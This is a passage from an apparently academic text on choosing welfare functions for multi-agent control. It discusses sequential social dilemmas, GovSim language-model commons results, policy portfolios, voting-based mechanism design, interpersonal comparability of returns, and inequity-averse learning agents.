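Here $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $G$ is the Gini coefficient, $t_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ picks an apple, and $b_i$ is the number of steps it spends out of play after a hit from the beam.

Efficiency and equality depend only on the returns, while sustainability and peace add other information. Suppose two groups collect the same number of apples in 1,000 steps, but one picks steadily throughout and the other has picked every apple by step 500. Sustainability is about 500 for the first group and 250 for the second. Peace is 12 for twelve agents who never hit each other, and each hit lowers it by 0.025 because one agent loses 25 of the 1,000 steps.

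### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Twelve self-interested agents, each with its own neural network, learned at the same time on an open map. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples lay within a radius of two squares, a 5% chance if there were three or four, and a 1% chance if there were one or two.

We have already seen efficiency start high, collapse and recover. Perolat and colleagues divide this history into three phases. The first, "naivety", lasted about 900 episodes. Peace rose because the agents found no benefit in using the beam and stopped, but sustainability was already falling as they learned to head for the densest patches.

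In the second phase, "tragedy", the apples ran out about halfway through each episode. Sustainability and efficiency both collapsed, even though every agent had become better at finding and picking apples.

"Maturity" began after about 1,500 episodes. The agents discovered that when apples were scarce, hitting a rival with the beam left more for themselves, and they gradually began doing it when apples were plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

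Measured by efficiency alone, the group did worse for a while and then recovered. Only the peace measure shows that it recovered because the agents kept removing one another. Each agent was trying to collect apples for itself, but a controller told to maximise the group's total return could also find that removing agents raises it.

The agents also fought more than was efficient. Perolat and colleagues estimated what agents would earn in groups that mixed policies with and without the beam. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so self-interest led all of them to use it. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

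Equality depended on the map. When walls divided it into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. If one region was also richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Adding entrances or removing the walls ended this advantage.

### The same idea for language models

Later researchers also used a list of measures, but changed which ones it included. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource and discuss how to manage it. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. A run lasts at most 12 months.

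GovSim replaces the average time of harvest with two measures: survival time, the number of months before the stock collapses, and survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12 months. Efficiency is the total catch as a percentage of the largest sustainable catch, which is 50 tons a month, or 600 tons over 12 months. Over-usage is the percentage of decisions that exceed the sustainable level. Equality is still one minus the Gini coefficient, expressed as a percentage. GovSim has no beam and no peace measure.

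Piatti and colleagues tested models available in 2024, all of which are now old. Their averages over the fishing game and two similar ones still show why a list can be useful:

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 57.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 90.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 30.3% | 89.6% | 47.0% |
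| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55.0% | 94.4% | 10.8% |

The Llama-3-70B agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run, which yields 100 of the possible 600 tons. But they shared those fish almost as equally as the GPT-4o agents shared theirs, much as policies C and D in the orchard have the same level of equality. Over-usage can also mislead, because a few excessive catches can end a run before there are many decisions to count. It was lower for Llama-3-8B than for Qwen-110B, even though Qwen-110B's groups lasted more than four times as long.

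In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a selfish newcomer joined them. Compared with groups without a newcomer, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and equality fell from 94.4% to 71.7%. Over-usage rose only from 10.8% to 15.7%, so a researcher who tracked that measure alone would have underestimated the damage.

### A few policies that cover many welfare functions

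Someone still has to choose a policy, and the number of possible policies may be enormous. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) proposes computing a small portfolio of policies for a person to choose from. It uses the power means $M_\alpha$ introduced earlier, which run from the sum through the Nash product to the minimum. A portfolio has quality $c$ if, for every $\alpha$ in this range, it contains a policy whose power mean is at least $c$ times the highest possible value.

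In the orchard, B alone is a portfolio of quality 0.8. It achieves 86% of the best average return (12 apples against 14 for A), 80% of the best minimum (8 against 10 for C), and at least 80% of the best value for every $\alpha$ in between. Adding C raises the quality to 0.86, and adding A as well raises it to 1.

The algorithm of Kim and colleagues starts near the minimum, but it doesn't need to use the minimum itself. For $N$ agents and $\alpha > 1$, the power mean is never more than $N^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ times the lowest return. This factor is $1/c$ when

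$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/c)},$$

so the best policy at this $\alpha$ is good enough for all higher values too. With three agents and $c = 0.9$, the starting point is an $\alpha$ of about 11.4. The algorithm then lowers $\alpha$ until it can no longer be sure that the current policy achieves the share $c$, adds the best policy at that point, and continues until it reaches the sum. The maximum size of the portfolio depends on $c$ and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but not on the number of agents.

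Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems. One was a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The second used data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers and must decide whom its health workers should also call. The third was a simulated taxi serving four routes. In each case, the algorithm chose from a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained.

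| Problem | Quality with 1 policy | With 2 | With 3 | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 (5 policies) |
| Health calls | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 (7 policies) |
| Taxi | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 (10 policies) |

A portfolio of seven health policies picked at random had a quality of only 0.67. In the taxi problem, quality sometimes fell as the portfolio grew. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies.

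The portfolio leaves out views that don't correspond to a power mean. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, or who cares about peace in the apple game, may find that none of its policies is close to what they would choose.

### Letting participants vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked the people affected. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets 10, and the other three all get the same amount, which is at most 10. Each player decides how many coins to put in a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule, which the researchers call a mechanism, divides it among the players.

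The researchers compared three familiar mechanisms. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the rich player contributes 5, and the others contribute everything they have. The fund then grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Mechanism | Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times one's own contribution | 8.0 | 6.4 |
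| Liberal egalitarian | in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each mechanism has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of it back, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule rewards contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example gets back less than the 5 coins it put in, and would lose by contributing any amount. In the experiment, poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, but rich players didn't.

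To find a more popular mechanism, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. These virtual players voted according to their payouts relative to their endowments. A reinforcement learner then searched for the mechanism that would win the most virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned mechanism and ten under a rival, and voted between the two. Each mechanism's chance of being played again in a paid final block equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

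| Rival mechanism | Voters | Share preferring the learned mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Learned from simulated self-interested players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63% |

The learned mechanism mostly pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, like the liberal egalitarian rule, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Its lead over that rule disappeared when the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins. In that case it got 47% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half.

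The mechanism learned from simulated self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players whenever endowments were unequal. These players held three quarters of the votes, but the strategy failed because the rich player stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The referees rewarded the poorer players less than the learned mechanism did for contributing a large part of what they had.

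The number of votes is itself an objective, although Koster and colleagues argue that voting relieves researchers of having to choose one. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) lists it beside equality and total return as something a planner might maximise. Maximising votes gives each person the same weight, however much they gain or lose.

Voting works well enough in the orchard, where B beats A and C by two votes to one and beats D unanimously. But suppose someone proposes (17, 13, 0) instead of B's (16, 12, 8). Agents 1 and 2 would each gain one apple and vote for it, while agent 3 would lose all 8. The proposal would pass, although its sum, product and minimum are all lower. In the investment game, the rich player could defend itself against the majority by contributing less, but agent 3 cannot do that.

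Majority voting may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three people each vote for the division that gives them more apples, and the options are (15, 15, 0), (16, 0, 14) and (0, 14, 16). The second beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Koster and colleagues found no such cycles in their simulated tournament, but they could occur elsewhere.

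Koster and colleagues recognise the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They think it is less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged are the majority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. They also present the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to consider, and reject the idea of an "AI government". Adding protections means deciding how much a minority's losses should count against a majority's gains, which is the kind of decision voting was supposed to avoid.

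### Whether the weights can be avoided

Every approach in this section still requires someone to decide whether a gain in one measure is worth a loss in another, because a controller can implement only one policy at a time. Kim and colleagues object to giving decision-makers every policy that passes the Pareto test, because such a list offers no clear guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs. Their own portfolio is shorter, but choosing from it still involves weights. Anyone who picks B from A, B and C is choosing as if $\alpha$ were between about 0.46 and 4.8, even if they have no value of $\alpha$ in mind. The choice of measures also matters, because any measure left out has a weight of zero.

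Defenders of reporting several measures can accept all this and reply that separate measures open the weights to argument. If a researcher reports efficiency and peace separately, a reader who thinks the efficiency doesn't justify the agents' fighting can reject the outcome. A single combined score would hide the information needed for that judgement. I find this a convincing reason to report several measures, but it works only if the decision-maker also explains the choice and shows the alternatives, because otherwise the weights are as hidden as they were in the single score.

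Reporting several measures separately is also less useful during training. A learning algorithm needs a single score, or a fixed rule for combining several, to determine whether each change to a policy is an improvement. People can weigh the measures afterwards, but only for the policies that training has produced.

We can sometimes reject an option without weighting the measures. In the orchard, D has lower efficiency than C and the same equality, so we can discard it. But the fire that turned B's returns from (16, 12, 8) into (12, 12, 8) lowered efficiency and raised equality. Comparing these two measures without weights therefore doesn't rule it out, even though one agent lost and nobody gained. For this reason, a designer should apply the Pareto principle to the agents' returns before comparing any summary measures.

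### Agents that follow different welfare functions

Leaving the formula open can cause another problem when several designers each choose one for their own agent. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two players who want to attend the same concert. The returns are (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and (0, 0) if they choose differently.

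The sum is highest for Bach (5 against 4), and the minimum is highest for Stravinsky (2 against 1). The Nash product is 4 for both, but choosing between them with a coin toss that both players can see gives expected returns of (3, 1.5), with a product of 4.5. So each of the three welfare functions is highest for a different option. If one player chooses by the sum and the other by the minimum, they go to different concerts and get (0, 0), the worst outcome under all three.

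Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Agents from different training runs usually still cooperated in an iterated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, where there was one obvious way to cooperate. In a repeated version of the concert game and an asymmetric coin game, pairs trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs trained on different ones did much worse. They scored each result by whichever of the welfare functions rated it most favourably, so the low scores don't come from favouring one function over another.

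Some of the agents punished partners that stopped cooperating. In the asymmetric coin game, they sometimes mistook a partner's use of a different impartial welfare function for cheating and punished it, which made things worse.

The researchers then built agents that accept a set of welfare functions. Each agent starts with one function and picks again from its set if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it still considers cheating. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. But flexible agents can be exploited: one that accepts both the sum and a function that penalises inequality will end up following the second if its partner accepts only that one. Each designer therefore has a reason to build an agent that accepts only the function the designer prefers. If both designers do this and prefer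 different functions, their agents may get nothing.

People can rule out some proposals without agreeing on a formula. Stastny and colleagues compare returns of (15, 10) with (1, 11). By anonymity, (1, 11) is as good as (11, 1), and both players get more under (15, 10) than under (11, 1). Any welfare function that satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle therefore ranks (15, 10) above (1, 11), even though the second player gets one unit less.

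### How often the formulas disagree

In some settings, common welfare functions usually identify the same best outcomes. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, such as whether two rival states should limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario is structured as one of six simple games with two players and two actions. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product, measured from each player's worst outcome, identified the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios, and the exceptions were all versions of Chicken.

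In Chicken, each player can be safe or aggressive. Being aggressive against a safe player gives the highest return, $T$. If both are safe, each gets $R$, and a safe player facing an aggressive one gets $S$. If both are aggressive, both get the worst return, so $T > R > S$ and all three are better than a crash. The minimum is highest when both are safe. The sum is highest there only if

$$2R > T + S.$$

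This held in 61% of the Chicken scenarios. In another 33%, the two sides were equal, so the sum was as high when one player gave way as when both were safe. The Nash product is still higher for mutual safety in these cases, since two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. The sum was strictly higher with one player giving way in only 6% of the Chicken scenarios, or about 1.5% of the whole benchmark. So in most cases where the formulas differ, the sum rates the two outcomes equally and the other two formulas do not.

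The figures for Chicken depend heavily on the exact returns, which a language model generated. Cobben and colleagues redrew the returns at random, preserving the order of the outcomes and, in the prisoner's dilemma, the higher total return from mutual cooperation. The outcome with the highest total return changed in 67% of the draws for Chicken and never in the other five games. They therefore report results in the main text only for total return, which is reasonable for this set of games.

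The agreement comes largely from symmetry. The benchmark includes only games in which the players could swap places without changing the problem, and Stastny and colleagues argue that in such games all impartial welfare functions support the same solution if the players can toss a shared coin. This applies even to the disputed versions of Chicken. When $T + S$ is greater than $2R$, tossing a coin to decide who gives way earns each player an expected return of $(T+S)/2$, which is more than $R$, so the sum, the product and the minimum of the expected returns are all higher with the coin. The concert game isn't symmetric, and neither is the choice between A, B and C in the orchard, where no policy gives agent 3 the 30 apples that agent 1 gets under A.

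## Whether one agent's return can be compared with another's

Every return in the orchard is a number of apples, so it seems harmless to add agent 1's return to agent 3's. But the size of a return depends on how the designer wrote the reward function. The designer could pay agent 3 ten points per apple instead of one, or give it 20 extra points per episode whatever it does. An agent that maximises its expected return would make the same choices in every case, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which scale is the right one. As in the earlier example with three points per apple, the scale can still change which policy the designer picks:

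| Policy | Returns | Sum | Lowest return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, agent 3 times ten | (30, 9, 30) | 69 | 9 | 8,100 |
| B, agent 3 times ten | (16, 12, 80) | 108 | 12 | 15,360 |
| C, agent 3 times ten | (10, 10, 100) | 120 | 10 | 10,000 |
| A, agent 3 plus 20 | (30, 9, 23) | 62 | 9 | 6,210 |
| B, agent 3 plus 20 | (16, 12, 28) | 56 | 12 | 5,376 |
| C, agent 3 plus 20 | (10, 10, 30) | 50 | 10 | 3,000 |

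Multiplying agent 3's returns by ten moves the sum's choice from A to C and the minimum's from C to B, but the product still selects B. Adding 20 leaves the sum at A, because every total rises by the same amount, but moves the product from B to A. The minimum again moves to B. (D comes last throughout.)

### Four levels of comparability

Economists have worked out which welfare functions survive which changes of scale. The main results come from Amartya Sen, from Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and from Kevin Roberts. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, restate them for engineers, and Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give a more exact version. Both papers minimise costs, which we can turn round into returns. They start from three conditions:

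- **Weak Pareto.** If every agent gets more under one policy than under another, the first ranks higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking of two policies depends only on the agents' returns under those two, and not on their returns under any third policy.
- **Continuity.** A ranking that holds for returns arbitrarily close to the true ones also holds for the true ones.

If there are at least three possible outcomes and the rule has to work for any returns, these conditions imply that a single continuous function $W(R_1, \dots, R_N)$ determines the ranking, but they leave the choice of $W$ open. To choose it, the designer has to decide which comparisons between agents are meaningful, and then require the ranking to stay the same under every change of scale that preserves those comparisons.

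| Comparability | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Example of a meaningful statement | Welfare functions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal levels | the same increasing function applied to every return | under A, agent 3 has less than agent 1 | the lowest return, after adding anonymity and an equity condition |
| Separate scales | $a_i R_i + b_i$, with $a_i > 0$ | agent 3 gains 2.5 times as much from A to B as from B to C | one agent's return, or a weighted Nash product if there is a baseline |
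| Common units | $a R_i + b_i$, with $a > 0$ | from B to A, agent 1 gains more than agent 3 loses | a weighted sum |
| Full | $a R_i + b$, with $a > 0$ | both of the statements about levels and about gains and losses between agents | the mean plus a term for spread |

With **ordinal levels**, we can say who is worse off but not by how much. Taking the square root of every return preserves that information, but it changes which policy has the higher sum from A to B, so we can't use the sum. Hall and colleagues point out that the conditions, together with anonymity, leave any rule that uses only the return at one fixed rank, including the median or even the highest return. To single out the lowest return, they add an equity condition like the weaker version of Pigou-Dalton. The median fails this condition because moving one apple from agent 2 to agent 3 under policy B lowers it from 12 to 11.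 Continuity rules out leximin, under which a millionth of an apple for the worst-off agent can outweigh any loss to the others.

With **common units**, a gain of one point means the same for every agent, but a return of zero may not. A weighted sum is then the only way left to combine the returns, and it is also the form that Harsanyi's theorem gives. Anonymity makes the weights equal. Without anonymity, the designer can give some agents more weight, for example because each of them represents many people.

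**Full comparability** adds a common zero. The remaining functions have the form

$$W(R) = \bar R - g(R_1 - \bar R, \dots, R_N - \bar R),$$

where $W$ must rise with every return and $g$ must double when all the deviations double. The mean with a moderate Gini penalty has this form. A variance penalty does not, because doubling the deviations makes the variance four times as large. Full comparability is the strongest assumption of the four, yet it leaves the designer with the most choice, since the sum, the minimum and many mixtures of the two are all allowed.

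### Separate scales and the baseline

When each agent has its own unit and its own zero, the three conditions leave only dictatorship, where one agent's returns alone determine the ranking. To see why with two agents, suppose the rule ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1). Stretching and shifting each agent's scale separately can turn these into any two outcomes where agent 1 does better in the first and agent 2 does better in the second. The rule must therefore favor agent 1 in every conflict, however little agent 1 gains. If it ranks (0, 1) higher, agent 2 is the dictator by the same argument. A tie is impossible, because rescaling would make (2, 0.5) tie with (0, 1) too, and therefore with (1, 0), although both agents do better under (2, 0.5). Anonymity excludes dictators, so no rule satisfies it together with the three conditions.

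The way out is to weaken the independence condition. Under **partial independence**, the ranking of two policies may also depend on the agents' returns in one fixed outcome, the baseline. If $d_i$ is agent $i$'s return in that outcome, and every agent does better than this under the policies being ranked, the only rules left are

$$W(R) = \prod_i (R_i - d_i)^{c_i}, \qquad c_i \ge 0,$$

with at least one $c_i$ above zero. Anonymity makes the exponents equal, which gives the ordinary Nash product of gains.

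Adding 20 to agent 3's returns also adds 20 to its baseline, so its gains over it don't change and B stays first. Changing the unit still multiplies the product by the same number under every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking either.

### Sharing water and roads

Shilov and colleagues apply the theory to irrigation. A regulator divides a fixed amount of water $\bar X$ among farmers, and farmer $i$ gets a benefit $q_i x_i$ from $x_i$ units. The regulator can't reliably estimate $q_i$, which depends on soil, crops and rain, so they assume separate scales. The baseline is no water. Farmers usually own different water rights, so Shilov and colleagues drop anonymity and use the rights as the exponents $c_i$. The logarithm of the welfare function is then

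$$\sum_i c_i \ln q_i + \sum_i c_i \ln x_i .$$

The first sum doesn't depend on how the regulator divides the water. The second is highest when $c_i / x_i$ is the same for every farmer, so

$$x_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\bar X .$$

Each farmer gets water in proportion to their rights, regardless of the unknown $q_i$, and many places already use this rule. Suppose two farmers with equal rights share 100 units, and a unit is worth 1 to the first and 4 to the second. Maximizing the sum gives all the water to the second farmer, maximizing the minimum gives 80 units to the first and 20 to the second, and maximizing the product gives each of them 50. A regulator who mixed up the two values would reverse the first two allocations but not change the third.

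The product protects against a mistaken scale but not against a mistaken shape. If the first farmer's benefit actually grows with the square root of the water, the product of true benefits is highest when that farmer gets 33 units and the second gets 67. Hall and colleagues give the general condition. If a designer can measure only a stand-in for what agents really gain, the product ranks policies correctly as long as

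$$\text{measured gain}_i = \lambda_i \,(\text{true gain}_i)^{k},$$

where $\lambda_i > 0$ can differ between agents but $k > 0$ must be the same for all of them. In the example, the true gain is proportional to the measured gain for one farmer and to its square root for the other, so no single $k$ works.

A good choice of baseline can make the condition easier to meet. Hall and colleagues discuss grid operators who have to limit the output of household solar panels. Power used at home is worth different amounts to different households, and the operator can't observe this. But once a household has covered its own demand, it sells any further power at the same price per unit. If the baseline is the point where a household sells nothing, the operator only needs to measure exports.

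The traffic example of Shilov and colleagues has 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters. The long-distance group first drives to where the short-distance group starts, and each driver then takes either a fast or a slow road to the same destination. Suppose that the first stretch takes 20 minutes, and that total delay is lowest with 40 cars on each road, when the fast road takes 10 minutes and the slow one 30. Without any control, drivers crowd onto the fast road until both roads take 25 minutes.

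| Comparability | Objective | Who uses the fast road | Average journey, long-distance and short-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common units | lowest total delay | either group | any averages that add up to 60 minutes |
| Full | lowest total delay plus a multiple of the longest delay | the long-distance group | 30 and 30 minutes |
| Separate scales | highest product of savings compared with uncontrolled traffic | each group half the time | 40 and 20 minutes |

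Under full comparability, the long-distance commuters get the fast road to make up for their first 20 minutes, but under separate scales those 20 minutes cancel out, because they are part of the journey with or without the controller.

Twenty minutes of travel is easy to measure, though. Shilov and colleagues justify the separate scales by suggesting that long-distance commuters may have preferred a large house to a short journey. That is a moral judgement about which disadvantages people should bear themselves, and someone who lives far away because of high rents could reasonably reject it. They accept that a comparability level can express such a judgement as well as a lack of information, but a designer who relies on one should say which of the two it expresses.

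Designers also assume comparability without noticing. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) observes that wholesale energy markets often treat a unit of energy as fully comparable between participants because it has an economic value. A price puts everyone's energy in the same unit, but it doesn't show that a euro matters equally to a steelworks and a poor household.

### Why percentages need a common zero

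A function that ranks policies correctly can still give meaningless percentages. In the orchard, B's total is 86% of A's. If we add 20 to every agent's returns, A still has the highest total, but B's is now 94% of it. Shilov and colleagues prove that, under common units or full comparability, calculations with values of $W$ are meaningful only if they are built from ratios of differences. For example, going from D to A raises the total 1.25 times as much as going from D to B, wherever zero is set. For the Nash product with a baseline, ordinary ratios are meaningful too. Kim and colleagues measure portfolio quality as a percentage of the best power mean, which makes sense only if zero is meaningful.

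The same problem affects the price of anarchy, a common measure of how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. It divides the total cost of the worst stable outcome by the lowest possible total cost. For the short-distance commuters in the traffic example, the ratio is 25 minutes to an average of 20, or 1.25. If they all first spent 20 minutes on an access road, the ratio would fall to 45/40, or about 1.13, although nobody would drive differently afterwards. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces costs with savings, measured from the cost at which each traveller would give up the journey.

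That paper also shows that the alpha family's members between the sum and maximin fit none of the four levels, because adding the same number to everyone's returns can change the ranking they produce. They become admissible if agents have common units and the designer applies the formula to gains over a fixed baseline. The paper presents this as the only admissible form, but a rank-weighted sum of gains also keeps its ranking under the same changes of scale. Excluding it would require a further condition, such as the prioritarian's view that an agent whose return never changes shouldn't affect the choice.

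### Agents that compare themselves with others

Some learning agents compare returns themselves. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike inequality, called inequity aversion, and Hughes and colleagues built it into reinforcement learners. An inequity-averse agent maximises

$$U_i = R_i - \frac{\nu}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(R_j - R_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(R_i - R_j,\, 0).$$

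The weight $\nu$ sets how much the agent minds having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The weight $\beta$ sets how much it minds having more, which they call guilt. Rewards arrive at different steps, so the agents compare running totals in which older rewards fade:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t ,$$

where $\gamma\lambda$ is below 1.

The two terms helped in different games. In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents found solutions in which two regularly cleaned the river. In Harvest, a version of the apple game where agents can fine one another, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much, but the group lost a large part of its rewards to fines.

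Envy also led to levelling down. In a smaller game, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour hadn't yet eaten. Envious agents pressed it, even though it gained them no apples.

Both penalties subtract one agent's return from another's, so they assume full comparability. This assumption is reasonable when all the agents have the same rewards and abilities, as in Clean Up and Harvest. Hughes and colleagues warned that designers need to choose the mix of inequity-averse agents with particular care in games with asymmetric outcomes.

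### Unequal agents in a social dilemma

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, study such games. In a two-player social dilemma, each player has four possible returns: $R$ if both cooperate, $P$ if both defect, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. Each player must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection ($R > P$), to being exploited ($R > S$) and to taking turns at exploiting each other ($2R > T + S$). There must also be a reason to defect, such as greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The dilemma is asymmetric if any of the four returns differs between the players.

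In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The arrows show the conversion from years in prison, written as negative returns, to normalised values.

| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner cooperates | (−1, −6) → (0.67, 0.67) | (−3, −5) → (0, 1) |
| First prisoner defects | (0, −8) → (1, 0) | (−2, −7) → (0.33, 0.33) |

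Suppose both prisoners are inequity-averse and compare their raw returns. If both cooperate, the second prisoner is 5 years behind and gets $-6 - 5\nu$. If it defects instead, the gap narrows to 2 years and it gets $-5 - 2\nu$. Defecting therefore gains it $1 + 3\nu$, whether the first prisoner cooperates or defects. This gain grows with $\nu$, which measures how much it minds having less. The first prisoner is always ahead, and with $\beta$ above 1/3 it cooperates whatever the other does. The prisoners therefore end up at (−3, −5) and serve 8 years in total, one more than if both had cooperated.

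Demir and colleagues instead place each agent within its own range before comparing:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}} .$$

The normalised value is used only in the comparison terms, so each agent's own rewards are unchanged. Mutual cooperation now counts as equal, with a normalised value of 0.67 for each prisoner. Defecting against a cooperator saves either prisoner a year but puts that prisoner one unit ahead on the normalised scale, so cooperating is better if $\beta$ is above 1.

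Their learning method makes two other changes. Agents with more influence get larger weights on the comparison terms, and each agent relies on what it can see and what visible neighbours pass on, rather than on knowing everyone's rewards. Demir and colleagues added all three changes to inequity aversion and to a related method, social value orientation. That method turns the ratio between the others' average reward and the agent's own into an angle, and penalises the agent for departing from 45 degrees, where the two rewards are equal.

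One test used Coins, a game in which two agents each have a colour. An agent gets a reward for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses points if the coin was its colour. In one version, the high-reward agent got 1.5 per coin and lost 3 when the other took one of its coins, while the low-reward agent got 0.5 and lost 1. Selfish learners picked up every coin and averaged about zero, because the penalties cancelled the rewards. For example, a high-reward agent that takes 50 out of 100 coins earns 75 points, but it loses 75 if the other agent takes 25 of the high-reward agent's coins. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation. With the three changes, both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

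In Harvest, five agents got a reward of 1.5 per apple and five got 0.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With social value orientation, both groups fired the beam equally often, but high-reward agents were out of play more. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting them to narrow the gap. This fits the incentive, though high-reward agents hitting one another could produce the same figures. The modified method removed the difference.

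The experiments support the three changes together but don't isolate the effect of normalising. Demir and colleagues also set the weights by hand. For inequity aversion in Coins, they used a weight of 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward agent.

### What normalising assumes

Normalising by range removes differences in unit and zero, but it still compares agents, because it treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for every agent. Across the four orchard policies, agent 1's returns span 26 apples and agent 2's span 8, so one of agent 2's apples counts as much as 3.25 of agent 1's. This weighting is reasonable if the ranges differ only because the designer chose different units, but it understates what agent 1 can lose if agent 1 has more at stake.

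Normalising can also hide real disadvantages. The prisoners count as equal at 0.67 each, although one serves one year and the other six. Demir and colleagues want to detect whether agents are cooperating, so it makes sense for them to ignore the five years that the second prisoner serves in any case. But a designer who wants to know which prisoner is worse off needs the information that normalising discards. Demir and colleagues motivate their method partly by comparing it to progressive taxation, which also requires knowing who earns more. In their method, that information has to come from the hand-set weights.

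The ranges also depend on policies that nobody chooses. When the orchard returns are normalised and added up, B comes first with 2.18 and C second with 1.98. Now add a fifth policy with returns (4, 104, 3). Its normalised total is only 1, but it widens agent 2's range from 8 apples to 100, so agent 2's normalised gain from B over C almost disappears. C then comes first with 1.29 to B's 1.26, although no agent's return under B or C has changed. Hall and colleagues use a similar example to show that normalising by range violates the independence condition.

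Demir and colleagues normalise each agent's running total using the range between the lowest and highest totals that agent has had so far. Suppose two agents both started from 0. One has 2 now and has never had more, while the other once had 10 and now has 5. Their normalised values are 1 and 0.5, so the poorer agent counts as ahead and receives the guilt penalty. Demir and colleagues report that the ranges settle quickly during training, but the range of an agent that others always keep away from the apples would also settle, at a low level.

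A designer can avoid the last two problems by fixing a best and a worst outcome for each agent in advance. Hall and colleagues accept this as a deliberate way to relax independence, and cite the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a bargaining rule that uses such extremes. The designer then has to choose two reference outcomes for each agent, whereas the Nash product needs only one, and has to justify assuming that the distance between them matters equally for every agent.

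## Equality over time and under chance

So far, the orchard's returns have been fixed numbers. When chance affects them, a controller that maximises anything other than the sum has to decide whether to apply its welfare function to the agents' expected returns or to their actual returns. Suppose two agents can either have 5 apples each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 apples and the other none. With the coin, each agent expects 5 apples, so the Nash product of the expected returns is 25, the same as for the certain division. But one agent always ends up with nothing, so the product of the actual returns is 0.

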